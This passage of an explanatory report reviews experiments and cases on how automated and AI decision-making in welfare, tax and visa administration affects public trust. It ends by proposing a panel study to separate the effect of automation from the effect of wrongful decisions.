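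Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". They expect the public to support AI at first because of early efficiency gains, then turn against it as the problems become better known. This remains a forecast, because their experiment did not follow participants over time.

The descriptions also differed in more than whether officials or AI did the work. In the welfare version, officials took four to six weeks, were sometimes inconsistent and overlooked documents, while the AI took days, applied the criteria consistently and caught more fraud. People may have trusted the government more because it had become faster and fairer, and they might have reacted the same way to a better-staffed office. The problems were also described in strong language. In one tax description, overworked officials rubber-stamped the AI's assessments, and no human reviewed an objection until the taxpayer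 sued.

Another study comes closer to isolating the effect of automation. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) told people in the United States and Britain how much faster an AI program would decide a welfare claim, and how many more eligible people it would wrongly refuse. British participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely an official) to 100 (definitely the AI). When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as officials, they still slightly preferred officials on average, with a mean rating of 45.4.

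They would also accept some mistakes in return for speed. On average, American participants tolerated an increase of about 2.4 percentage points in wrongful refusals for each week saved, and British participants an increase of about 5. The Americans started from a wait of eight weeks and the British from four, so saving a week may not have meant the same thing to both groups.

The British participants also said how their trust in the government would change if it adopted each program. They expected to lose trust over the programs they disliked most, and extra errors were more strongly linked to lost trust than extra speed was to gained trust. These are correlations between two answers from the same person, and people may predict their own reactions badly.

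Neither experiment specified whether the system used fixed rules, a predictive model or a language model. Participants responded to the word "AI" and a description of the system's performance, so the results may not apply to software that enforces an income limit without being presented as AI.

### Claimants are warier than the public

Across the combinations of speed and error, benefit claimants were less willing than others to let AI decide. The gap was 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the American sample, where a fifth of participants were claimants, and 5.7 points in the British sample, where about half claimed Universal Credit. The difference is modest, but an ordinary opinion poll would largely obscure it because most of the public are not claimants.

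Non-claimants also misjudged claimants' views. Dong and colleagues asked some participants to answer as they thought the other group would, and paid the British ones for accurate guesses. British non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by less than one point, which could be chance. Non-claimants who had claimed another benefit in the past or knew a claimant did not guess noticeably better.

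In another study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants cared almost as much as other respondents about wrongful refusals, but only about half as much about speed. An agency that advertises faster decisions may therefore find it easier to win over taxpayers than claimants.

Dong and colleagues told some of the British participants that a claimant could appeal to a human official. The participants believed this, but it had no detectable effect on their preferences. This seems at odds with Wuttke and colleagues' finding that people reacted strongly to AI they could not challenge. Perhaps people assume that they can appeal, and think about it only when they can't.

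The evidence on language models is thinner. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) examines their use in benefits systems. One participant feared that AI would be more likely to deny people benefits, while others thought its apparent neutrality might protect claimants from a biased caseworker. These comments show a range of expectations, but not how common each one is.

### What reasons and failures do

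Governments often respond to distrust by promising transparency, which can mean publishing an algorithm or explaining a decision. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested both in experiments about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised trust more than making the algorithm accessible, and some of the effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker. The effects differed between the two situations, so they may depend on the kind of decision.

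Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, reports a mixed outcome in which explanations raised trust again, but this time access to the algorithm also affected trust.

An explanation may raise trust even if it is not particularly useful. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, showed Dutch participants a mock version of a police system that gives the public recommendations. They ran two experiments, with 717 and 1,005 participants. In the first, every type of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

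If that is right, an agency could raise trust without correcting any errors. A benefits office might add a friendly paragraph to every letter, see its ratings improve and receive fewer appeals, while its software kept using the wrong income figures. In a better test, researchers would send people explanations of both correct and incorrect decisions and measure whether they could tell which decisions were wrong.

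Failures in automated systems reduce public trust, some more than others. In *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2021) surveyed 1,460 American adults in 2019 about predictive algorithms in child welfare and pretrial release. Everyone read about an algorithm, and most also read that it was biased, that officials could not see how it worked, or that it replaced human contact. On a scale from −10 to 10, bias lowered trust in the algorithm's decisions by 1.33 points and opacity by 0.84. Trust was also 0.41 points lower among people who read about the loss of human contact, but that difference could be due to chance.

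Liberals and conservatives reacted similarly to these failures, but the participants came from an online marketplace for paid tasks. None of them read about a biased official, so the experiment cannot show whether people judge software more harshly than humans for the same fault.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people, covering benefits among other areas of policy. Participants generalised more broadly from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. For example, someone who learns that one state miscalculated a disability benefit is more likely to expect similar mistakes elsewhere if software made the error than if a caseworker did. A careful agency can therefore lose trust because of another agency's bad system. The same tendency could help overseers if it prompts people to check similar systems, though the experiments did not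 test that.

Together, these experiments suggest that people's trust in an agency depends on how it treats them, and that they also slightly prefer human decision-makers. Nearly all of the experiments used hypothetical decisions and participants with nothing at stake. The evidence on the perceived fairness of algorithms also comes almost entirely from Western democracies, according to research described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*.

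### After Robodebt and the Dutch scandal

Victims of Robodebt and of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal have described fear of the authorities and a lasting loss of trust in them. Their testimony is strong evidence that such harm happens, but it cannot show how large the effect was. Nobody had asked them about their trust before they were given false debts, and the victims who testify may differ from the rest.

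The effect on the rest of the population is even harder to measure. Australia announced its refunds in May 2020 and the Dutch government resigned in January 2021, both during the pandemic, when lockdowns and vaccines were also changing what people thought of their governments. Comparing polls from before and after each scandal would not separate its effect from those of the pandemic.

Eindhoven University of Technology's *Transparancy concerns affect how people perceive and trust AI* reports a survey of 2,500 Dutch citizens about five uses of algorithms. People's concerns about transparency shaped how fair and accountable they thought the systems were, and in turn how much they trusted them. The survey helps explain why some people trust algorithms less than others, but it does not show whether the childcare scandal changed anyone's trust in them.

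None of this evidence separates the effect of automation from the effect of injustice. Robodebt combined software with unlawful debts and a department that ignored rulings against it, and in the Dutch case a strict reading of the law caused most of the financial harm. Victims could have lost just as much trust if clerks had calculated the debts by hand and sent the same letters.

A British case could help researchers distinguish the effect of automation on trust from the effect of being wrongly accused. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as having been overpaid. It pursued some of them for debts they did not owe because official guidance was flawed. Finding everyone affected will take about two years and a review of 200,000 cases. Researchers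 could compare these carers' trust in the department with that of people whom software had wrongly accused of owing similar amounts. If trust were equally low in both groups, the injustice would be a likelier explanation than automation. The comparison would still lack a measure of trust from before the mistakes.

### How visa applicants fill in the gaps

A Canadian study of visitor visas shows how people respond when official reasons contain little information. Visas differ from benefits because a person who meets the conditions for a benefit is normally entitled to it, whereas a visa officer has to judge whether a visitor will leave again. Most visa applicants also live abroad, where they cannot vote in Canadian elections and may struggle to use Canadian courts.

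Canada's immigration department uses a predictive model to sort applications by complexity. The model can approve an applicant's eligibility in simple cases, but only officers can refuse an application. Officers do not see the model's rules or analysis. The department chose a decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of simple questions, partly because it is easier to explain than more complex models. A government peer review praised its transparency.

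*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official assessment of this system with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, but only nine ask for a long written answer. It rates the system's overall impact as moderate and the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

About 5 percent of the posts (some 160) dealt specifically with visitor visas. In one, a user asked whether C$1,500 was enough for a four-hour stopover, after a friend who had declared that amount was refused for insufficient finances. Other users advised applicants to include a letter from their employer or proof that they owned property. They also wondered whether having an American visa would speed up processing, and compared their own waits with the official estimate, which had risen from about 210 days to more than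 390.

Applicants were trying to work out the hidden criteria from one another's results. Das and colleagues point out that this helps people with ordinary cases more than those with unusual ones. They also warn that applicants might misrepresent their circumstances to match what they think officers want, which would lead to more checks and longer delays. They did not measure how often applicants misrepresent themselves.

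The study did not measure trust either, and people who were refused or faced a long wait are probably more likely to post. Since officers make every refusal, the applicants were often trying to understand a human decision explained in standard wording. The posts are therefore better evidence of the effects of uninformative explanations than of the effects of automation. They also show that a model can satisfy expert reviewers without helping applicants understand their own cases.

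The same could happen with benefits. If claimants learn from a forum that a certain answer triggers a check, some will avoid giving that answer even when it is true. But an auditor who read the forum might notice 50 people describing the same strange refusal long before any of them reached a tribunal.

### How trust affects what overseers see

The evidence is stronger for the effect of failures on trust than for the effect of trust on oversight:

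| Possible link | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Learning of bias or secrecy lowers trust | Measured in experiments |
| One system's failure makes people expect other systems to fail | Measured in experiments |
| Unpopular welfare software lowers trust in government | Correlation in one survey |
| Distrust stops eligible people from claiming | Conjecture |
| Distrust stops claimants from reporting changes or appealing | Conjecture |
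| Visible harm leads to lawsuits, protests and press inquiries | Documented in individual cases, but nobody measured the part that distrust played |

Dong and colleagues warn that people may not apply for benefits if they fear being falsely accused of fraud, but their experiments did not track applications. Indiana's Medicaid enrolment stayed low after the state brought back its old process. Lasting distrust could explain this, but people may also not have heard about the change or not have wanted to go through the paperwork again.

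Distrust could also help explain why some claimants don't report changes in their circumstances. The Public Accounts Committee reports that the amount British claimants missed out on by not telling DWP about such changes rose by about a fifth in 2024-25. Disabled people whose condition had worsened were particularly affected. Some may have feared that contacting DWP would put their existing benefit at risk, while others may not have known that they could get more. The committee wants DWP to evaluate how well it encourages people to report changes, and DWP could use that evaluation to ask claimants whether fear kept them from doing so.

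If distrust keeps people from appealing, it can make a bad system look better. In the earlier example, an agency made 10,000 wrong decisions, 5 percent of the people affected appealed, and 300 won. If only 3 percent appealed, 180 would win at the same success rate. The agency could then report a 40 percent fall in successful appeals even though its software made as many mistakes as before.

Distrust can also bring a system under scrutiny. A commentary from the Hertie School, a German university, describes three protests in 2020: a lawsuit over Australia's Robodebt, a student's petition against the algorithm that graded British school-leavers, and a public outcry that stopped the Chinese city of Suzhou from launching a "civility score". The commentary argues that challenges to the Australian and British systems succeeded only once a large audience could see the harm.

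Scrutiny may depend on people discovering that others have the same problem, as well as on how much they distrust the government. This may explain why the British grading algorithm lasted days while Robodebt lasted years. The students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. Robodebt letters arrived one at a time, and many recipients probably assumed that the mistake was their own.

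Since December 2025, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has been able to require banks to provide information to help it check whether people qualify for benefits. The Public Accounts Committee found that the department had not fully explained how it would use its new powers in a way that supports public trust, and asked for a yearly report on how often it uses them and with what effect. Such a report could strengthen trust if the checks prove accurate, but would give people good reason for distrust if they do not.

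### A panel study that starts before the software

To find out whether automation itself changes trust, researchers would have to survey the same claimants before an agency adopts a system, then six months, one year and three years later. The agency would choose by lottery which offices switched first. Claimants in every office would answer the same questions, with separate ones about the latest decision on their claim, the agency, the tribunal and the government.

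Experts would recheck each participant's decisions without knowing whether an official or the software had made them. This would sort participants into four groups, according to who or what made their decisions and whether those decisions were correct. Every letter from the automated offices would disclose the software, but a randomly chosen half would do so in the first line and the rest near the end. This would help separate the effect of knowing about the software from the effect of the service.

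The size of the study would depend on how often offices make wrong decisions. If answers varied as much as they did in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, researchers would need about 770 people with wrong decisions from each kind of office to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. If one decision in 20 were wrong, they would have to survey about 15,400 claimants from each kind of office. They would need even more because people who use the same office tend to have similar experiences. A national agency handles enough claims to run a survey that large.

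With participants' consent, researchers would link the answers to records of claims, reported changes and appeals, and keep following people who left the programme. This would test the conjectures in the table, for example by showing whether people who distrusted the agency but trusted the tribunal appealed more often than those who distrusted both. A separate panel of non-claimants, surveyed every year, would provide the measure of earlier trust that was missing when the Australian and Dutch scandals broke.

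If trust fell throughout the automated offices, even among people who received correct decisions as promptly as before, the likely cause would be automation itself. If trust fell only among people who received wrong decisions, and fell equally whether a person or software had made the mistake, the cause would be the injustice. If it fell more when software had made the mistake, automation would be making the same injustice more damaging to trust.
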